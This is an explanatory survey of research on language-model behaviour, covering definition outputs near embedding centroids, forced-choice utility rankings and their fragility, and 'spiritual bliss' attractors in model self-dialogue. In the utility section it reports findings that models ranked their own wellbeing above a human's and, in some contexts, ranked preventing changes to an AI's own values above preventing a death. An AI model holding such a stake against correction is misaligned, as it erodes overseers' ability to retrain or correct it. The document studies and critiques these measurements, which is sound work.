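Watkins doubted that training data could explain which groups appeared. The models rarely mentioned the Roman Catholic Church, though it is far larger than the Church of England. They named several communist parties but never the Democrats or Republicans, despite the enormous coverage of American elections. The word-by-word account is a plausible explanation. Under it, whether a group appears depends on how often its name follows these particular words, not on how often people write about the group. "The Church of" leads naturally to "England" but not to "Roman Catholic". The commenter noted that "member of the Communist Party"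 was a notorious phrase in the McCarthy era, when American officials hunted for communists, whereas people usually call someone "a Democrat" or "a Republican". Counting these phrases in the training text would be a good test of this explanation.

### Why different inputs lead to the same answers

A likely reason such different inputs produce the same openings is that none of them contains any information about a word. The template still indicates that a definition comes next, so the model continues with phrases that suit many definitions. Watkins himself compared this to someone guessing the definition of a word they cannot see or hear. Low temperature does not explain why the openings are the same across such different inputs.

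Another commenter used this idea to explain contradictory definitions such as "a person who is not a person". In this account, the model starts with the common pattern of a thing that lacks some property, but the empty slot doesn't indicate which property, so the model repeats a word that fits the grammar. The commenter suggested blocking the model's attention to the first "person". If the account is correct, the model should then produce something more sensible, such as "a person who is not a librarian". Neither the commenter nor Watkins reported a result.

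Several readers suspected layer normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal vectors to a standard size. Watkins had placed most of his points either much closer to the centroid than real tokens or much further away. One reader suggested that a very large embedding could overwhelm the signal that marks it as the word to define, while a very small one would contribute almost nothing. In both cases, the model would in effect be defining a missing word.

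The empty-string prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so it shows that extreme embeddings are not necessary for these answers. Watkins replied that this rules out a central role for layer normalisation, but layer normalisation could still explain why extreme points have the same effect as an empty slot.

### Changes to the prompt

Watkins tested two other templates on GPT-J, with 50 points at each of 18 distances. The first, "According to the dictionary, '…' means", completely changed the answers near the centroid. At distance 0.1, about 90% of the definitions were "'to be' or 'to become'", and definitions about people who belong to no group no longer appeared. When the template named the Oxford English Dictionary instead, 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". The definition of the centroid therefore depends heavily on the template, so it is poor evidence of a concept at the centre of the model's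 knowledge.

At greater distances, the original themes largely survived. From about distance 1, both new templates again produced group members, clergy and states of being, and between 5 and 20 they produced holes, small round objects and royalty. At 10,000, more than three quarters of the definitions from the first new template began with "a person who is a member of". The themes therefore do not depend on the exact wording of the original prompt. However, all three templates prompt for a dictionary definition, so something they have in common may produce the themes. A reader suggested using a sentence in which a character sees the unknown thing and understands it to be something. This would have been a better control prompt, but Watkins did not report trying it.

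At temperature 0, GPT-4's base version produced the definition about the clergy for eleven differently worded prompts. One of them began "According to the dictionary". Changing "the" to "my" in that prompt changed the answer to "to make a hole in something". Someone who had tried only the eleven prompts would have reported that the answer was very robust to rewording.

Even the type of quotation mark affected the outputs. In one test at temperature 0.5, the prompt included the words "a person who is not a member of the Church". With double quotation marks, more than 30% of the outputs continued with the name of the Latter-day Saints, and nearly all the others with the Church of England. With single quotation marks, none mentioned the Latter-day Saints. Watkins does not give the number of outputs, so the name could have been rare rather than absent with single quotation marks.

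The 30% is the share of outputs that named this church after the prompt had supplied everything up to "Church", so it does not show how often GPT-4 would define an empty string this way. The temperature also affected the figure, probably by making the Latter-day Saints look like a less likely answer than they were. If the choice came down to one token with two possible values, a 30–70 split at temperature 0.5 would correspond to about 40–60 in the model's own probabilities.

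### Definition trees

Watkins also built definition trees for the centroid and the empty string in each of the sixteen models, which are better evidence than single greedy answers. Each tree starts with the prompt and branches into the likely first tokens, then into the likely tokens after each of those, with the model's probabilities attached. The top branch is the greedy definition, and the other branches show alternatives that greedy decoding leaves out.

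The trees show more variety than the greedy answers. In *Pythia-1b-deduped*, the greedy definition of the empty string describes a member of a group of people in the same place at the same time. Lower branches contain first-person sentences such as "I am in love", which Watkins had not expected. These sentences look more like the beginning of a quotation than a definition, probably because the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark.

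The trees leave out improbable branches because they would otherwise be endless. Most of the trees for Pythia 1b and OpenLLaMa 3b had a cutoff of 0.0001. If the cutoff applies to the product of the token probabilities along a branch, a twelve-token definition appears in full only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 0.46 (0.46¹² is about 0.0001). Specific definitions will often fall below the cutoff, even if thousands of them together hold most of the probability. The trees therefore show the first few tokens well but complete definitions much less well.

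A tree also describes only one prompt, and even points very close to the centroid can produce different definitions. Pythia 1b's greedy definition of the centroid was a person "in a state of mind to commit a crime". None of the 50 random points at distance 0.1 from the centroid produced that definition, although real tokens in this model lie about ten times further away.

These limits matter because readers drew large conclusions from a single tree. In *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology*, Watkins discussed the prominence of sexual and procreative themes in the tree for GPT-J's centroid. *Breaking News* (2024), a blog post about psychoanalysis, took the result to mean that "a man's penis" was the meaning most likely to lead to any other meaning. But the branches of a definition tree are possible continuations of a sentence, and their probabilities show which words tend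 to follow which after this prompt, not that one concept is the basis of the others.

### The shells around the centroid

Part of the original interpretation rested on geometry. Watkins had found that nearly all of GPT-J's tokens lie about 2 units from the origin, the point where every coordinate is 0, and about 1 unit from the centroid. He pictured them in the intersection of two hollow shells and thought training had put them there.

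Several commenters pointed out that random points in a space with many dimensions form such shells anyway. Suppose each of n coordinates varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of σ. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of n squared deviations, and in a sum of so many terms the high and low values largely cancel out. For normally distributed coordinates:

typical distance from the centre ≈ σ√n

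standard deviation of that distance ≈ σ/√2

The relative spread of the distances is therefore about 1/√(2n), or 1.1% for 4,096 dimensions. GPT-J's figure is about 8%, so its tokens are not distributed this simply, but the distances still fall in a narrow band.

A commenter called leogao demonstrated the effect with 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The points' distances from the origin cluster around √(1,000 × (3² + 1²)), which is 100, and their distances from their own centre cluster around √1,000, or about 32, so a single random cloud seems to form two shells. The same calculation works for GPT-J, whose centroid is 1.718 units from the origin. The square root of 1.718² + 1² is 1.99, almost exactly the radius Watkins had measured for the larger shell.

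Another commenter, Carl Feynman, added that distances from any other reference point would show the same kind of band. Watkins accepted that training had not created the shells and added a correction to the post. However, Dmitry Vaintrob noted that GPT-J's centroid lies much farther from the origin than the average of many random vectors should, so training may have pushed all the tokens in a common direction.

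The correction concerns where the tokens are and does not explain why definitions change with distance from the centroid. But the geometry does help explain why a random point carries so little information about any word. In so many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A random point one unit from the centroid is therefore not close to any token. It is about 1.4 units from almost all of them, roughly the average distance between two tokens (1.419).

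### How much of the pattern is real

Three findings suggest that the decoder did not create the whole pattern. First, the same definitions appeared in several families of models. Two models produce the same sentence under greedy decoding only if both give the highest probability to the same token at every step, which is unlikely unless their probabilities have something in common.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models can produce the same greedy text from quite different probabilities, and these models were also trained on similar text. GPT-J and the Pythia models, for example, were trained on versions of the Pile, a public dataset. A reader who gave the empty string to cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is one answer from one model, but it suggests that the training text strongly affects the answer.

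The themes also appeared at temperatures above 0. At 0.33, GPT-4's base version defined the empty string as a small round piece of metal, an object with a hole through it and a person outside one's own religion. These answers cannot be an artefact of greedy decoding. But 0.33 is still a low temperature. If one token is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is eight times as likely at 0.33. Watkins wrote that a batch of 100 outputs usually contained a handful of definitions about holes, so most were about something else.

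Finally, the themes also appeared without artificial points, both with the empty string and with glitch tokens. Glitch tokens are real tokens that rarely occurred in the training data, so training probably left their embeddings close to their random starting values. Watkins asked GPT-3 to define several dozen of them and listed eleven definitions that resembled GPT-J's, including "a person who is not a Christian". This is good evidence that the artificial points did not cause the whole phenomenon, but the listed definitions do not show how common such answers were.

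These findings make it likely that base models share a tendency to produce generic definitions when a dictionary-style prompt contains no information about the word. They do not show that groups, churches and holes are especially important to how the models represent the world. Showing that would require finding the same themes in unbiased samples and in responses to prompts that do not ask for definitions.

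It is also hard to know how much of the pattern came from Watkins's choice of themes. In the comments on *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology*, a reader objected that such a large collection left a huge amount of room to find whatever patterns were most eye-catching. The reader asked how many random points Watkins had tried before he found the disturbing definitions he discussed, and wanted to see the boring ones too. Watkins replied that he knew the danger of seeing patterns in model outputs. He had run hundreds of these experiments and had seen holes everywhere in small numbers, which was why the concentration around one point had struck him. He shared the full set of definitions from around that point, and the reader welcomed the chance to do "my own Rorschach test". (A later section covers selective reporting in general.)

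His raw lists let readers check the themes against the other outputs. The table shows how many of the 50 definitions from *OpenLLaMa-3b* contain certain words at four distances from the centroid. Real tokens in this model lie about 1.25 from it.

| Distance | "member" | "hole" | "journey" or "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 50 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

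Group membership is clearly a real feature of these outputs, and it becomes much less common near the distance of real tokens, as Watkins reported. Holes are a much weaker theme. At distance 1, twice as many definitions mention journeys or travel as holes, but travel is not among the sixteen themes in the 2024 post. A reader interested in journeys could have used the same definitions to argue that the model is especially prone to writing about them.

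## Preferences and values measured by forced choice

To find out what a model values, researchers often show it two outcomes at a time and require it to pick one. They repeat this for thousands of pairs and fit a single ranking to the choices. The ranking looks like a list of the model's values, and some of these rankings are alarming. Researchers disagree about whether such a ranking reflects the model's values or only its answers to one kind of question.

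### From choices to a ranking

The simplest method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item i a score θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i chosen over j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. Suppose a language model picks Florence over Rome 60% of the time and Rome over Venice 75% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 3, so the odds of Florence over Venice should be 4.5, a probability of 82%. If the model does pick Florence over Venice at that rate, scores of 1.50 for Florence, 1.10 for Rome and 0 for Venice fit all three rates.

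Now suppose it picks Venice over Florence 70% of the time. Its preferences then form a cycle, and no ranking can match them. The fitting procedure returns one anyway:

| Pair | Observed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Florence over Rome | 60% | 42% |
| Rome over Venice | 75% | 57% |
| Florence over Venice | 30% | 48% |

The fitted ranking puts Rome first and Florence last, even though the model usually picks Florence over Rome. Researchers therefore check how well the ranking fits. They leave some pairs out of the fit, use the scores to predict the model's choices on those pairs, and count how many predictions are correct. They also count cycles, which would appear in 25% of triples if the choices were random.

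A Thurstonian model works similarly but gives each item two numbers, an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two items' averages differ by 1, the item with the higher average is chosen 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

A good fit shows that the choices agree with each other, but not what they are based on. Suppose a model always picked the city whose name comes first in the alphabet. It would choose Florence over Rome, Rome over Venice and Florence over Venice. These choices contain no cycles, and the scores would predict every hidden pair. Swapping or relabelling the options would not change the ranking, and neither would translating the names into Italian, because Firenze, Roma and Venezia are in alphabetical order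 too. The hidden pairs can't expose the rule because they use the same question as the others, but a question that described the cities without naming them could.

### The case for real preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair they selected in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian ranking to each model's choices.

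Larger models chose more decisively, and the fitted rankings predicted their choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Part of this improvement could come from narrower output distributions. Suppose a model picks Florence over Rome 60% of the time and Rome over Venice 60% of the time, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If each of the three pairs is sampled once, the choices form a cycle 22% of the time. Raising both figures to 95% lowers the cycle rate to 0.5%, although the ranking is the same. However, decisiveness alone cannot produce a ranking, because a model could be completely decisive and still choose in cycles.

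Other results fit the idea that the rankings reflect something like values. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. Models also tended to value situations that were likely to lead to good outcomes, and this tendency disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the stated probabilities unrealistic. They could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

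The rankings also held, and the choices remained coherent, when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, changed the capitalisation or option labels, or put unrelated text in front. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) summarises these checks. The results are good evidence that option letters and positions did not create the rankings.

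The most alarming results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers N of each good X, such as lives saved in a country, and fitted the curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as one unit of another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

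These rates are much less stable than the rankings they come from. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values. Suppose a is 0.4 and the combined spread in the Thurstonian formula is 1. At a ten-to-one rate, the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 82% of the time. If a small change in the question reduced that share to 73%, the rate would fall to about 4.6 to one.

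Later studies changed the wording, the options, the context or the task. If a preference disappears or reverses when researchers reword the same question, it is an artefact of the wording. If it changes predictably with the situation, it is conditional, so a single ranking describes only one situation. A preference may also hold across many questions without affecting what the model does in other tasks, in which case it is a real pattern in the answers but not evidence of a goal.

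### Preferences that depend on the wording

GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality is the clearest candidate for an artefact, because it disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered the model a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably reply that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright and still show it in its choices. But if the preference appears only when the model has no neutral option, it is a poor predictor of how the model behaves when it can decline to choose.

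In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording a question affects choices with no right answer, using numbers, first names and the names of fictional cities. For each kind of item, they made 200 pairs and asked about each pair in both orders with 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model, nearly all at temperature 1.

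All five models tested shared some strong preferences when results were averaged over the 50 questions. Larger numbers won 70% to 79% of comparisons, but only 41% to 55% in three simulated rankings with an arbitrary order. Names that start with a vowel won 60% to 76% of comparisons against names that don't.

Some questions strengthened, weakened or reversed these preferences. In all 21 distributions that Blumer and colleagues examined, the results varied between questions by more than sampling noise could explain. The most extreme question asked which item the model "would put first", and the model overwhelmingly picked the name that came first alphabetically or the smallest number. A researcher who had used only this question could have found a ranking that fit the answers very well and reported a preference for small numbers.

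Defenders can reply that "put first" is a different question, and that nothing is at stake in a choice between 412 and 87. Preferences about nuclear war or human lives could be much more stable. Trhlik and colleagues provide some support for this. When they paraphrased questions comparing two countries, such as which has the more interesting culture, Llama 3.3 70B's choices changed significantly in only 3 of 30 tests, where chance alone would produce one or two. Rewording therefore seems to explain some but not all fitted preferences.

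### Changing an option by degrees

If someone prefers outcome A to outcome B, they should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether a ranking extends to new cases. They cite the philosophical objection that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy and proves little.

The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each to form a seven-step ladder. A ladder about religious freedom might run from permission to worship at home to full legal equality for every faith. People and another model checked the ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, at temperature 0. A ladder passed against a given statement if the win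 rate never fell from one step to the next stronger one.

The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When choosing directly between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so the ladders themselves were not confusing. A model could therefore pick step 5 over step 4, but choose step 4 over some other statement and then choose that same statement over step 5.

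Models failed more often on some subjects than on others. With reasoning switched on, they passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data.

Pass rates did not clearly rise with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano passed 25.3% of the time, the larger Mini 54.1%, and the full GPT-5.4 41.3%. This weakens the claim that coherence grows with scale, although the sample is only three models from one family and the measure of coherence is different. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

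The best reply is that the test is very strict, since a single dip anywhere in the six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went the right way. The general trend was also strong. A formula based on the step number and the comparison statement predicted hidden choices with an average score of 91.8%, where 50% is chance. Shuffling the steps reduced the score to 66.4%.

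Greedy decoding makes the pass rates harder to interpret. If the model's probability of choosing a ladder statement drops from 51% to 49%, its recorded win rate can fall from 100% to 0%, while a much larger drop from 90% to 60% doesn't change the recorded rate. A flat curve also passes, because it never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat and it had the fewest significant upward trends, so it may have passed partly because the ladder hardly affected its choices. A base model had the lowest pass rate, but the researchers read its probabilities directly, so even tiny dips counted against it.

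These results show that a ranking of fixed statements does not reliably extend to slightly different ones. The original preferences were not necessarily artefacts, since most choices still moved in the expected direction.

### Preferences that change with the context

Models often have to choose between two outcomes while writing something for a user. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the type of writing affects the choice. They gave five models either the bare question or the question with a statement that each was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

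The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Switching contexts changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, it did so in 22 of 60 tests (37%), compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. At the significance threshold used, chance alone would produce 5%.

Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when writing for a video blog, and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Random wording effects would be unlikely to move every model the same way.

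The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings from different contexts were almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings within the human life and animal categories were among the least stable, while those of world events such as nuclear war hardly changed. The overall correlation can be high despite such changes because nearly any rankings that put a cure for Alzheimer's above a nuclear war will correlate strongly.

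When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video blog script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts it did so for none. A safety researcher could therefore report either that the model puts its own values above human lives or that it does not, depending on which context they tested.

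Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes in each context. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure is not directly comparable to the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, which is a ratio of lives, not utilities. Some of the variation comes from noise, since the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. Still, the variation is a good reason not to treat an exchange rate from one prompt as a fixed property of the model.

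Defenders can argue from the correlation of 0.96 that the broad values are stable. They can also argue that a model writing for Reddit picks what suits Reddit, just as a speechwriter's drafts need not reveal the speechwriter's opinions. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preference from changes in what the model thinks the user expects. But the same doubt applies to the bare question. The models answered it in a formal, essay-like style, and only the Reddit rankings differed more from those in the other contexts. There is no obvious reason to treat the answers to the bare question as the model's own and the rest as adapted to an audience.

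In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between pairs from a list of 200 films. All eight favoured critically acclaimed but commercially obscure films over box-office hits that critics had ignored, picking the acclaimed films 66% to 88% of the time. Asking four of the models which film they "prefer", "like more" or find "closer to your taste" gave similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.85. Repeated runs with the same wording correlated about as closely, with averages of 0.83 to 0.93. When the researchers asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3.

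This is how a conditional preference should behave, staying the same when the question is reworded but changing when the question asks for something different. A critic who loves slow, obscure films might also recommend something else for a family evening.

Jee and Shaw also found fewer cycles than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples instead of 16.1% to 19.9%. They take this to mean that the choices were more coherent than the model assumes. But they used temperature 0, while the prediction applies to random draws. If a language model's probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, greedy decoding (temperature 0) would always pick the film with the higher score, and no cycles would appear. The low number of cycles is therefore at least partly an effect of the decoding.

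### One ranking or several

A model's choices could also come from several rankings at once. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- Florence, Rome, Venice
- Rome, Venice, Florence
- Venice, Florence, Rome

Each of the three rankings is consistent, but Florence beats Rome in two of them, Rome beats Venice in two, and Venice beats Florence in two, so the combined choices form a cycle. With unbiased sampling, each of these preferences would appear about 67% of the time. If greedy decoding picked the more probable answer for each pair, the model's choices would form the cycle every time and look firmly irrational.

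Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such mixtures in seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings of the prompt and presented the options in both orders.

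The researchers first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain the choices. If Florence beats Rome 60% of the time and Rome beats Venice 75% of the time, Florence must beat Venice at least 75% of the time under a ranking with equally noisy items. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

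Chawla and colleagues say the rankings their test rules out include the Thurstonian one. But the test does not rule out the version Mazeika and colleagues used, in which some items can be noisier than others. Suppose Florence, Rome and Venice have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Florence then beats Rome 92% of the time but Venice only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking.

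True cycles are stronger evidence, because in a Thurstonian ranking the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced one in the car dilemma, choosing to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings in it. This number is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. In the car dilemma, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers to the same dilemma gave 2.57. A mixture often predicted hidden choices better than a single ranking did.

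It is less clear that these rankings represent different sets of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took 4.86 rankings, although that question has one correct order. Those rankings probably reflect different guesses or mistakes, and some of the rankings in the moral task could too. The fitting method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer in tests on simulated data. The extra rankings could plausibly describe errors around one main order, though this explanation fits Gemma 4 31B's moral choices better than DeepSeek-R1's.

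If the mixture account is right, the answers are inconsistent because each follows one of several rankings, and a hidden condition determines which one. An average over many answers then does not describe any of these rankings.

### Rankings and behaviour

Even a stable ranking may not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted a separate ranking for each model on four kinds of outcome: lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, animals saved by species, and political policies. The 28 rankings predicted choices held out from the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, so the preferences were very coherent by the usual standard.

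The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

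The researchers ran three further comparisons to check that the judges could detect a difference and that the models could produce one.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Does not | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
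| Success funds a harmful cause | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The preferred outcome led to reliably better texts in none of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to make an effort did so in 25. Preferred outcomes also did no better than no outcome at all. The results allow at most a small effect and are strong evidence that these rankings did not act as incentives in these tasks.

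A defender could reply that a good employee works equally hard for every client, and that developers train models to do the same. Many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, so the model may have had little reason to work less hard for them. Consequences can matter, since models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful. But training to refuse harmful requests could explain this without a ranking.

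In economic games, too, preferences estimated from single decisions only partly matched those estimated from strategic play (*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, 2026). Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in single decisions than in strategic play. Under both methods, they gave almost no weight to inequality between the players.

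Other evidence suggests that preferences do affect some behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. This is close to the incentive effect that Zhou and Ackerman did not find. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are choices between outcomes, like the answers used to build a ranking, but the quality of an essay is not. A fitted ranking may therefore predict what a model will recommend better than how hard it will work.

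## Patterns that form when a model reads its own output

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. A tendency too slight to notice in one reply acts again at every turn and can end up dominating the conversation. (The repetition loops described earlier come from the same feedback within a single output.) Researchers study this feedback without a human in the loop by letting two copies of a model talk to each other or having a model rewrite its own text repeatedly.

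Suppose every message in a conversation about Italy is either practical, such as advice on trains, or reflective, such as a thought about why people travel. After a practical message, the next one is reflective 5% of the time. After a reflective message, the next one is practical 1% of the time. The table shows the chance that the latest message is reflective.

| Messages since the start | Conversation began practically | Conversation began reflectively |
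|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 38% | 92% |
| 20 | 59% | 88% |
| 60 | 81% | 84% |

If a is the probability of switching to the reflective style and b the probability of switching back, the chance of a reflective message approaches a/(a + b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, that is 83%. Each message multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a − b, or 0.94, so after 60 messages the conversation's starting style has little effect.

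An attractor is a state, or group of similar states, that a process approaches from many different starting points and then tends to stay in. In this example, the attractor is the reflective style. Someone who read only the last messages could conclude that the model is preoccupied with the meaning of travel, even though it answers a practical message with another practical one 95% of the time.

Temperature changes both the strength of an attractor and the time it takes to appear. If a single token decides the style of each message, and the chance of switching at T = 1 is 5% from practical to reflective and 1% from reflective to practical, then T = 0.5 reduces these chances to about 0.3% and 0.01%. In the long run, 96% of messages would then be reflective, but only 15% of the conversations that began practically would have become reflective after 60 messages. With greedy decoding, no conversation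 that began practically would ever become reflective.

### Paraphrases that go in circles

In the simplest loop, one model follows one instruction repeatedly. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a model that paraphrases a text, then paraphrases the result, and so on. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise the outcome as a stable two-step cycle, in which version A leads to B and B leads back to A. The paraphrasing study attributes the cycle to next-token prediction reinforcing itself.

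If decoding is greedy and the model sees only the latest version, its rewrites must eventually cycle. There are finitely many texts below any length limit, and once one of them recurs, everything after it recurs too. But if each of a million possible versions led to another picked at random, the average cycle would have about 630 steps. A cycle of only two steps therefore shows that the model tends to undo its own rewording. The model may still have more than two ways to express the idea, since many unbiased samples from version A could produce many different paraphrases.

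Ko and Geiping cite a 2026 study by Tacheny that extended the analysis to negation prompts and found that prompt design strongly influenced whether successive texts converged or continued to vary.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known example of an attractor comes from the report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Two copies of Claude talked to each other under a prompt that gave them no task. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

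Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which each copy slightly intensifies the other's positive tendencies, so a small bias grows with every exchange. If the change were irreversible and equally likely at every message, a chance of less than 4% per message would be enough for 90% of conversations to change within 60 messages. The high frequency is therefore poor evidence that Claude is strongly inclined towards spiritual language in any single reply. Ko and Geiping say the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

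Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether other models reach the same state. For each of seven models, they ran five dialogues between two copies of the model. Each dialogue began with "Hello!" and had 60 messages, 30 from each copy. A prompt described both copies as AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic. They used each provider's default sampling settings and switched reasoning off.

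A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read each transcript and assigned it to one of six phases:

1. Initialization
2. Metacognitive transition (comments on the conversation itself)
3. Philosophical exploration
4. Gratitude emergence
5. Spiritual or meditative convergence
6. Symbolic compression

The researchers counted phases 5 and 6 as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The attractor therefore occurs in some models from other developers, and not all of Anthropic's models share it.

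The transcripts partly support the labels. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 dialogue reached "In profound gratitude and peaceful silence", and both Gemini speakers eventually wrote little more than "[Presence.]". But five dialogues per model is a small sample. Even if only 55% of a model's dialogues ended in bliss, all five in a sample would do so about 5% of the time.

The judge's instructions also affect what the study could find. They describe the bliss attractor as a documented pattern and list typical words for each phase. All six options are stages on the way to bliss, so the judge has no option for a conversation that settles somewhere else. In one Grok 4.3 dialogue, the speakers followed an invented court case, and both kept opening late messages with "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch". The study lists this dialogue under phase 1, although it looks as much like an attractor as the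 meditative ones do.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues did correct for one likely error. A dialogue that is winding down into farewells can resemble phase 6, because both consist of short, repeated messages. They had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify overlapping windows of 14 messages. They accepted a phase 6 label only if at least four consecutive windows before the closing block of identical messages were in phase 4 or higher. (A later section covers errors by judge models.)

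### Whether the starting point matters

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the bliss attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt, because models reach it from different starting points. However, the main dialogues all had the same instructions and first message, so the starting points differed mostly in the models' own first replies.

Their additional tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash suggest the opposite. All five of its standard dialogues ended in bliss. The researchers then ran one dialogue in which the prompt described the model as a tax accountant, one in which the accountant helped clients evade taxes, and three in which the first message was an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!". None of these five ended in bliss. If the starting conditions made no difference, the chance that all five bliss endings would fall in the standard dialogues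 would be 1 in 252.

The arithmetic dialogues kept the original prompt, which offered complete freedom, so changing the first message was apparently enough to change the ending. Three dialogues are too few to show how often this would happen. The dialogues might also have drifted towards bliss if they had continued, as the practical conversations at T = 0.5 would have in the example.

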